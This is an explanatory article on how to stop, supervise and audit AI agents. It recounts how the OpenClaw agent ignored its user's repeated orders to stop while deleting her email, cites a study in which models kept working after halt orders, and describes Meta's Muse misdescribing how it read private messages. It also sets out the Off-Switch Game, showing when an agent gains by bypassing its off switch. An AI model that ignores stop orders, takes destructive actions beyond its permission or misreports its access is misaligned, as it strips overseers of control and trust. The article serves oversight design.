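Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains what probably went wrong. A model's context window, which holds the conversation and everything the model has read, can fit only a limited amount of text. Yue's large inbox filled it, so OpenClaw condensed the earlier material, a step known as compaction. The condensed version kept the task but omitted her condition.

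Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows four messages from her:

- At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The assistant carried on throughout. One of its commands was meant to trash all mail from before February 15 that wasn't on a keep list, and it later wrote a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked about it afterwards, the assistant replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete them. Mail services usually keep trashed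 messages for a while, so she may have lost less than the headlines suggested.

The cause of the violation is less certain than most reports imply. Yue blamed compaction, but when she asked the assistant about the rule, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in OpenClaw's files, and thought she might have missed one. The whole account comes from her own posts and screenshots.

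OpenClaw had a working stop command. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply on X pointing out that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. The software around the model recognised that word and acted on it directly. Yue never sent the word on its own, so the software passed her orders to the model as ordinary conversation. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders would now work, but it does not include "stop deleting my email".

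### What a stop has to do

Yue's case shows first that a stop must not depend on the model reading a message and obeying it. By default, OpenClaw passes any message the user sends during a task to the model at its next step, unless it is a recognised command. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested orders to halt on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while they checked a server's health. The order arrived after their first or second command, and neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. Their replies acknowledged the order every time it appeared in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output.

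Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same setting, so the result depends on the model. Models also complied more often when told not to start than when told to stop. When a notice at login told automated agents to stay out, four of the five models tested withdrew in 55% to 100% of the runs in which they received it. This may be because a model that has already begun still has a task to finish.

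Munirathinam then had the software that runs the model end the task as soon as the order appeared. This worked in all 120 trials, compared with 23% when the model was only asked to stop. It worked every time because the model had no part in the decision, which is the reason to build a stop this way. All the models named here are several generations old, and newer ones may comply more often, but a supervisor who relies on compliance would still risk the model not stopping.

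A stop must also work from wherever the supervisor is, and a button on the phone doesn't guarantee this. In the workplace chat service Slack, clicking stop on an assistant's session cuts off the text it is writing on screen. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, Slack then notifies the app behind the assistant, which must end the work and confirm that it has. If a developer handles that notice badly, the text stops but the assistant keeps sending email.

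The stop also has to reach queued work and helper assistants. OpenClaw's assistant can start helpers, which can start helpers of their own, up to five levels deep by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that the chat command /stop ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels the active helpers at every level. One of the narrower abort commands available to other software leaves the helpers running. Commands that the assistant deliberately started in the background also keep running after a stop. OpenClaw instructs users to ask the assistant to end them, which again makes stopping depend on the model.

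Killing the process, which worked for Yue, may no longer stop an assistant permanently. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a September version in which eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but it also means helpers can continue their work unless someone has explicitly stopped them or changed the credential they worked under. Similarly, Cloudflare's forced stop for developers ends a helper and all of that helper's own helpers, but the helper restarts, with its stored data intact, the next time the main assistant calls it.

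A task can still have output on its way after it has been stopped. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a system for replacing a task while it is running. The system first revokes the old task's authority to publish anything, and only then cleans up what is left of it. An office could follow the same order by taking away the assistant's power to send before looking for whatever is still running.

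Finally, somebody has to test the stop command. Yue spent weeks testing how well her assistant sorted mail, but she didn't know which word would halt it. The office manager could set the assistant to label 200 old newsletters, with one helper running and a second task in the queue. The manager could then send the stop command from a phone and count the labels that appear afterwards. OpenClaw makes this easier by reporting how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop. The test is worth repeating after each update, because OpenClaw changed its stop phrases in February and its restart behaviour in September.

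### Five kinds of stop

A supervisor can interrupt an assistant at several points, and a stop that is quick at one of them may do nothing at another.

| Stop | What it halts | How fast | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The assistant's next step | When the current step ends | The whole job, though the assistant keeps its place |
| Cancelling one action | That action only | At once if it hasn't started; afterwards, often not at all | Later steps that assumed the action would happen |
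| Ending the process | Everything the assistant is running on that computer | Within seconds, once somebody reaches the computer | Half-written files; commands that other machines have already received |
| Withdrawing credentials | All use of that account, from any computer | At once if the service checks every request; otherwise when the current login expires | Any job that needs another step, including a repair |
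| Isolating a device | All traffic to and from the device | As soon as the connection drops | The device itself, which keeps its last settings, right or wrong |

Cancelling is the least predictable of these. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes a software library for motorised equipment in which the stop command jumps ahead of everything in the queue, yet a move to a set position always runs to its end once the motor has received it. The command can interrupt only open-ended movement and a few maintenance cycles. A supervisor who assumes that "stop" works the same way on every command will be wrong about most of the motor's work.

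Ending the process works well when the assistant runs on a nearby computer. When it runs in its developer's cloud, the strongest stop the manager controls alone is usually to withdraw its access at the mail provider. The manager can do this from a phone, without the cooperation of the assistant or its developer. Yue might have saved some of her mail this way. It works best if the assistant has its own credentials, because changing a shared password can also sign the manager out. Withdrawing access doesn't recall replies that the mail service is already holding for delayed sending, so the manager has to delete those separately.

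A pause does the least harm if the alarm is false, so it is a reasonable first move when the manager is only puzzled. If the assistant is destroying something or has already ignored an order, the manager should immediately revoke its credentials instead.

### When stopping halfway is the worst choice

Suppose the firm has grown to twelve branches. Each branch's router has a direct, encrypted connection to each of the others, which makes 66 connections. A connection works only if the routers at both ends hold the same key. The assistant is replacing the old key with a new one on one router a minute, over a separate management line that doesn't use the key.

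Once it has changed k routers, every connection between a changed and an unchanged router is down. That makes k × (12 − k) broken connections:

| Routers changed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections down | 0 | 11 | 27 | 36 | 27 | 11 | 0 |

Alarms go off all over the company, and the manager presses stop after the sixth router, when the most connections are down. These 36 connections, more than half of the total, will stay down. Finishing the job would take six more minutes and lose 161 connection-minutes (36 + 35 + 32 + 27 + 20 + 11). Reversing it would lose the same number. If the manager instead leaves everything as it is for the 45 minutes it takes a technician to arrive, the firm loses 1,620 connection-minutes before the repair begins.

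The manager should finish the key change if it is sound and the alarms are only its expected side effect, and reverse it if something is wrong with the new key. If the manager no longer trusts the assistant, a separate program should reload the saved settings. If each router had used a confirmed commit, with no confirmation until all twelve had changed, the six routers already changed would return to the old key automatically when the commits timed out.

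Unlike with the twelve routers, an immediate stop was right for Yue's inbox. Each further deletion added to the harm, and stopping after any email would have left the rest of the inbox intact. A supervisor therefore needs to know before a job begins whether it is safe to stop partway through.

A safe state is one the system can stay in until a person is ready to deal with it. Essential services work, the supervisor can reach and change everything, and no pending action will change the situation on its own. Twelve routers are in a safe state if they all have the old key or all have the new one, but not if six have each, even though no single router is faulty. A mailbox is in a safe state when no reply is waiting to go out without a person seeing it and no client is relying on a promise that nobody is tracking.

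The standard halt message that Munirathinam proposes allows an agent to take "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state" before it reports and hands back control. This is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide what the minimal step is. In the example above, six more routers could fairly count as the minimal step. An assistant set on clearing out old mail could just as easily decide it needs to trash another 300 messages. The firm would do better to mark the safe points before the job starts and give the manager two controls, "stop now" and "stop at the next safe point".

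It is safe to stop the key change only before it starts or after it finishes, so the assistant should ask before starting and do the job when somebody is available. If the routers can accept both keys for an hour, a better plan is for the assistant to install the new key everywhere before it removes the old one. Stopping at any point then won't break a connection.

### Handing the work back

After the assistant stops, a person has to continue from where it left off. The table shows what the manager needs to see for the key change and for a morning of client mail.

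| What the manager needs | Key change | Client mail |
|---|---|---|
| What is finished | Six routers hold the new key | Replies sent, with their recipients |
| What is uncertain | The seventh received a command but didn't answer | One reply that may or may not have left |
| What is still pending | Five untouched routers; any timers still running | Held replies, queued tasks, active helpers |
| What other people expect | Branches told that calls would work by noon | Prices offered, deliveries booked, answers due today |
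| How to go back | Where the old settings are | The original threads, the trash folder, the price list |

The uncertain items need the most care. If the manager resends a reply that may already have gone out, the client may get it twice, and if the manager doesn't, the client may get nothing. Somebody has to check the sent folder or log in to the seventh router to find out what happened. The list of finished items should also come from the routers and the mailbox, not from the assistant's summary.

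Before the assistant undoes or repairs anything it has done, it should check the current state of the mailbox or routers and show the manager its plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long website tasks in which the user added to the request, revised it or withdrew part of it midway. Even capable assistants often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the changes they had already made with what the user now wanted. OpenClaw builds in part of this safeguard, since helpers that resume after a restart first check any step whose outcome is uncertain.

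To take back control, the manager needs out-of-band access to the mailbox, the routers and the booking system, through logins that the assistant doesn't have permission to change. Unused logins tend to stop working without anyone noticing, for example because the password expires or the codes go to a phone that someone has replaced. Signing in by hand once a month would reveal these problems before an emergency.

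### Whether an assistant has a reason to allow it

So far, stops have failed because of how people built or used them. A more capable assistant might also have a reason to avoid being stopped, since it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out when such a reason exists.

In their game, an assistant is considering an action worth U to its user. U can be positive or negative. The assistant wants whatever is best for the user but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the user can switch it off or let it go ahead. The payoffs to the user, which the assistant is trying to make as large as possible, are:

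| The assistant | User switches it off | User lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational user allows the action when U, its value to the user, is positive and switches the assistant off when U is negative. Suppose the assistant could clear out old mail and estimates an 80% chance that this saves the user 10 minutes and a 20% chance that it wastes 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the user blocks the bad case. Leaving the off switch in the user's control is therefore worth 4 minutes more on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational user, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the assistant assigns some probability to both positive and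 negative values of U.

Waiting helps because the assistant learns from the user's choice whether the action was good, which it could not work out alone. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would at best tie with another option.

The result weakens when the user makes mistakes. Suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. The more confident the assistant is that the action is good, the less error it can accept:

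| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Waiting is better if the user errs less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | never better |

An assistant that is completely certain of what its user wants gains nothing by waiting for the user's decision, even if the user never makes mistakes. If the user might make one, the assistant expects a better result from acting without waiting. Sometimes this is the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an assistant that is certain and wrong would reach the same conclusion about an adult.

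The kind of mistake a user makes also matters. If a user never blocks a good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, waiting is still slightly better in the 80% case, at 4.5 minutes against 4. Careless approval protects the user very little, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to get around the switch, as stopping good actions does.

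For a more realistic user, who errs mostly when little is at stake, the paper gives a general formula. It assumes that the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the user becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from a user whose choices reflect what is good for them. The second is what the assistant would expect to lose if those choices were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the assumptions about the belief and the user's errors are typically unrealistic, and replaces them with a general solution in which the assistant's choice depends on five statistics.

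A designer can't solve the problem by making the assistant uncertain about everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking actions worth proposing, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also covers only a single decision, in which the user's choice is the assistant's only source of information. If the assistant had another way to learn what the user wants, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Today's assistants also don't calculate U before each step. Nothing suggests that OpenClaw assessed Yue's reliability and judged it too low, since the model received her orders and carried on with its task.

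The game is therefore better at showing which incentives to avoid than at predicting what a particular assistant will do. A manager has no practical way to check whether an assistant is as uncertain as it should be, but can check its permissions. The assistant's account should not have permission to change the assistant's stop settings, restore its credentials or restart it.

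## Audit records and how to check them

Most of the forty replies go out before the manager sees them, so most of the supervision has to happen afterwards, from the audit log. The log has to be detailed enough for someone who wasn't watching to find the cause of a mistake.

### Two log entries

The table has entries for reply 23, which quoted last year's price, and for the branch four trial that moved video calls to the fibre line.

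| Field | Email | Router change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 10:42:07 | Thursday 11:00:00 |
| Who or what acted | The office assistant, using its own mail login, for the manager | The office assistant, through the change program at head office |
| Permission | Standing permission of 14 April to answer routine client mail | The manager's approval of this one change, at branch four only |
| Information used | The client's email of 10:39; last year's quotation | A week of call-quality figures; the router's current settings |
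| Exact action | Sent the text in file M-23 to one recipient (full address in the entry) | Sent the nine commands in file R-4 as a confirmed commit with a ten-minute timer |
| State before | Client's question open; no price offered this year | Calls on the old line; old settings in backup 311 |
| State after | Price of €480 offered | Calls on the fibre line; other traffic unchanged |
| Result | Client's mail server accepted the message at 10:42:09 | Test login and test call worked; program confirmed the change at 11:00:50 |
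| Human decision | None before sending; manager had the notification open for 3 seconds at 12:31 | Manager approved at 10:58, with the prompt open for 41 seconds |

The email entry shows that the assistant made the mistake because it read last year's quotation and never opened the price list. The remedy is to make it open the list before it quotes. The entry also shows that the assistant may have exceeded its authority, because a price may not count as "routine client mail". A log that held only the sent message would show neither problem.

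The time a manager spends on a decision helps distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones. Nobody can check a two-page contract in 3 seconds. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, since the manager may have left the prompt open while doing something else.

The software that carries out the assistant's actions should write the log, recording each action in two steps. Before acting, it records the intended action and the permission for it, and it adds the result once the router or mail server has responded. If the assistant crashes in between, the manager can use the unfinished entry to see where to look. The log also needs entries for actions that a person or an automated check refused, for stop commands, and for every change to the assistant's permissions. Otherwise a later reader can't tell what the assistant was allowed to do at the time.

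### Why the assistant's own account is not an audit

An assistant's explanation of what it did can suggest where to look in the log, but it can't replace the log because it may be only a plausible guess. The explanation from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database may have been such a guess. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not match what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

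A dispute over Meta's agent Muse shows the difficulty. Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc. magazine, installed Muse on his iPhone and Mac soon after its launch on September 8, 2026. On September 19 it sent him a column idea, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. The idea came from a private text conversation with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten said he had never let it read his messages, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering that he had explicitly chosen not to.

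When Aten asked how it knew, Muse replied that the Mac app could see incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten checked for himself and found a synchronisation record that reached row 187,462 of the Mac's message database. A few notification previews would not explain that record.

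Meta answered that Muse can read texts only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that gives an app access to nearly all the files on the computer, and the Messages connector inside Muse. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta's David Singleton said even a bug in the app could not get around these protections. He also said that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong. Although the two sides disagree about nearly everything else, they agree that the assistant misdescribed how it got the information.

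Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of apps for that permission. The developer Manton Reece tested Meta's claim on his own Mac and reports in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026) that a test app without Full Disk Access could not open the message database. When he tried to reach the database through another app that did have access, the Mac prompted him to confirm. This is good evidence that the Mac's protection works as Meta described, but it doesn't show what the settings on Aten's Mac were on September 19. Reece thought it very hard to reconstruct what had happened.

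The row number in the synchronisation record can show how far a program has got without showing where it started, so a program that began with the newest message could leave the same number as one that had read all 187,462 rows. The number also doesn't show which permission was in force.

Muse can also reach private messages on a Mac through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that a Reuters test got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, and that the test also worked on a Mac through these tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. This route could explain how Muse got information about a conversation on the screen, but it probably doesn't explain the database record.

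A log kept by the Mac itself would have separated the explanations:

| Explanation | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Aten turned the access on and forgot | The time he granted each permission |
| The settings screen was wrong | A permission in force while the screen showed it as off |
| A bug let Muse in | A read of the database with no permission in force |
| Muse used the screen or notifications | Screen captures or notification reads, and no database read |
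| Aten misread the synchronisation record | No database read that matches it |

It matters that the Mac keeps this log, because Meta is a party to the dispute and few of its critics would trust its own records. The log would need only the time, the app, the source and the number of rows read, not the text of any message. If Aten had turned on both settings, the log couldn't show whether he understood what they allowed.

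Apple responded on October 2 by promising to require "very explicit user action" before an app gets Full Disk Access, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Apple did not name Muse. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, notes that an app already could not give itself this permission, and that Apple had not specified how the new controls would work. A clearer request should mean fewer people grant access by mistake, but the user also needs a dated record of the grant to settle a dispute months later.

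The same kind of log would help explain the bank balances that Muse sent to a Meta employee. Constantin reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team thought Muse made such messages up in response to built-in prompts that push it to start conversations. If a complete and unaltered log showed that Muse had read no bank record before it wrote the balances, the team member would be right.

### Making later changes visible

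A hash makes alterations detectable. It is a number of fixed length that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a one-character change almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash together:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. In a toy version that can be worked by hand, each entry is a price the assistant quoted. Its hash is the last two digits of the sum of the price and 7 times the previous hash. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

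| Entry | Price | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 0 × 7 + 515 = 515 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 480 | 15 × 7 + 480 = 585 | 85 | 25 |
| 3 | 655 | 85 × 7 + 655 = 1,250 | 50 | 30 |

Entry 2 mistakenly quotes 480 instead of this year's price, 520. If someone changes the 480 to 520 to hide the mistake, the entry no longer matches its old hash, 85. A careful forger would also recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, making the log consistent again so that nothing in it reveals the change. But the last hash would then be 30 instead of 50, and a manager who had kept the original hash somewhere else would know that an earlier entry had changed.

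The latest hash therefore has to be stored somewhere the assistant can't write. The logging program could send it every hour to a storage account that accepts new files but doesn't allow changes, or every night to the firm's accountant. Entries made since the last copy have no protection, so with a nightly copy, an intruder could rewrite the day's log at five in the afternoon without being detected.

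A real log needs a much stronger hash than this toy version, where a price of 580 would also give entry 2 a hash of 85. A forger could use that price without changing the rest of the chain. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

A hash chain shows that an entry changed but not what it used to contain, so the firm also needs a spare copy of the log. Nor can the chain detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the assistant filled in the "information used" field itself and included a price list it hadn't opened, every hash would still be correct.

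An action that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, so the only way to find it is to compare the log with records that somebody else keeps. If the mail provider lists forty messages sent on Tuesday and the log has thirty-nine, one went out unrecorded. The routers keep their own history of changes, which can be checked against the log in the same way. A simple precaution is to route every action through the program that writes the log, and to have that program block irreversible actions whenever it can't write to the log.

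### How many actions to check

A complete log is useful only if somebody reads it, and the office assistant sends about 10,000 emails a year. Checking a random sample can show whether something is wrong. If a share p of actions is wrong and the reviewer recognises a share c of the errors they look at, then:

Chance of finding at least one error in n checks = 1 − (1 − p × c)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × c), rounded up.

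| Errors the reviewer recognises | Checks needed if 1% of actions are wrong | Checks needed if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 13.6% | 2,202 | 22,026 |

The bottom row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. A person auditing a log with no one waiting for an answer may well do better, and planting errors in the log would measure by how much. At half a minute per email, 299 checks take two and a half hours and 2,202 take more than 18. A manager who checks ten emails every working day would finish the smaller sample in six weeks and the larger one in about 44.

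The meaning of a clean result depends just as much on the reviewer's skill. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 299 checks, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the emails are wrong. If the reviewer recognises only 13.6% of errors, the firm can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about 7.3%, or nearly three wrong emails a day.

The formula assumes that the checks are random and spread over the whole period. Mistakes tend to cluster, for instance in the week after a price change, so checking 299 emails from one quiet week reveals little about the rest of the year. The assistant should not pick the sample, because it could then influence which of its actions a person sees.

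Sampling works well for detecting that errors exist, but it is unlikely to find all of them. If 100 of the year's 10,000 emails are wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 299 at random will find about three, and the other 97 clients will still have the wrong information. This is tolerable for reversible actions, because an error in the sample leads the manager to look for similar cases. A router setting, for example, can be restored as easily after a month as after a day if the backup still exists. An irreversible action gets harder to repair each day, so each one needs its own check.

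For the office, this means checking every email, since sending one is irreversible. Software can do part of this by comparing every outgoing price with the price list and every recipient with the thread. The manager can read each reply that makes a commitment, ideally the same day. Appointment confirmations that pass the software check can go into the sample along with the router changes.

### The privacy cost

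A log that contains every email in full is a second copy of the mailbox, often one that more people can read. It holds messages from clients, job applicants and others who never agreed to have them copied. Apple raised a related concern about Full Disk Access in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. It said that, for communication apps, the permission can also compromise the privacy of the people users write to.

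Most audits don't need the full text of a message. The entry can hold a reference to the message, the recipients, the permission and a hash of the text, while the text stays in the mailbox. A reviewer opens it only when checking that message. For documents the assistant only read, the name and version are usually enough. It makes sense to keep the full text of quotations and promises, because the firm may have to prove what it offered long after someone has emptied the mailbox.

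Storing only a hash of each text in the chain also lets the firm delete the text without losing the chain's evidence of tampering. If the chain held the text itself, erasing a former client's messages at their request would break every later hash. Anybody could work out a short text, such as a price, from its hash by trying every likely value, so the program should add a long random number to the text before it calculates the hash, and delete that number with the text.

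The log also records when the supervisor looked at the phone, how long they kept each prompt open and which errors they missed. An employer could use these records, like scores from planted errors, to judge staff, and people who know this may leave prompts open to look diligent. The firm can avoid much of this problem by giving individual times only to the supervisor and whoever investigates a specific incident, and reporting monthly averages to everyone else. The European Union's AI Act gives firms a legal reason for restraint too, since it lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk.

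### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles deal with logs and human oversight. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer".

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
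| 14 | Provider | A person can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields an entry must contain, so a log could comply and still omit which quotation the assistant had read. The minimum retention period of six months is also short for auditing. If a firm kept entries only that long, a manager who needed 220 working days to complete a sample would find the early ones gone. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like Article 14 describe what overseers must be able to do but hardly consider whether people can do it at each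 decision.

The Act treats network management as high-risk only in some cases. Its list includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, as explained by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the system has to protect the infrastructure directly against risks of physical harm to people or damage to property, and a system used for cybersecurity doesn't count. The Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component.

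The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, defined safety components more precisely. It excludes systems that have no safety role and are used solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that reroutes a telecoms operator's traffic to improve video calls would therefore usually fall outside the high-risk class, even if a mistake could cut off a whole region. If the same mistake could also block emergency calls, there is a serious argument that the assistant is high-risk. The office's branch routers are not critical infrastructure in the first place.

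The test is based on physical danger, but the outages at Facebook and AWS did most of their damage by making services unavailable. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a May 2026 Commission report listed issues to monitor, including proposals to extend the infrastructure category to systems that are integral to reliability and continuity.

A personal email assistant usually isn't high-risk because answering mail and arranging meetings aren't on the list of high-risk uses. Whether a person approves its messages doesn't change this, since the class depends on the system's intended purpose. The result would be different for an assistant meant to filter job applications or evaluate employees. A developer can't avoid the high-risk class with a disclaimer in its terms if its marketing encourages such uses.

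The Act can also treat an office as the provider, with a provider's logging duties, if the office turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the office would have to meet the logging duties for software it may be unable to inspect.

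None of the four articles applies yet. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed them:

- For the listed uses, including infrastructure and employment, they apply from December 2, 2027. The original date was August 2, 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes.
- For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.
- For high-risk systems already in use, they apply only after a significant change in design, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

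McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the exception for infrastructure systems in use before December 2027. The exception may not cover AI assistants for long, because developers change them every few months and one of those changes could easily be significant.

Data protection law applies to logs from any class of system, and the amendments confirm that the AI Act doesn't override it. An office that keeps its clients' messages in an audit log needs a lawful purpose and a limit on how long it keeps them. It can't use the six-month minimum to justify keeping them longer than that.

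### Rules in the US and Singapore

US federal agencies already have to log events on their computer systems, whether a person or an AI assistant causes them. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls they use from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires each record to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or systems involved. That covers about half the fields in the two entries above. The basic list omits the information the assistant relied on and the time a person spent on a decision, which matter much more for an AI assistant than for ordinary software. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

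Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what agents can do, keep people accountable and monitor agents after release, but it is voluntary. A private firm in either country that wants its assistant to keep entries like those for reply 23 and branch four will mostly have to choose a product that records them or write the requirement into its contract.
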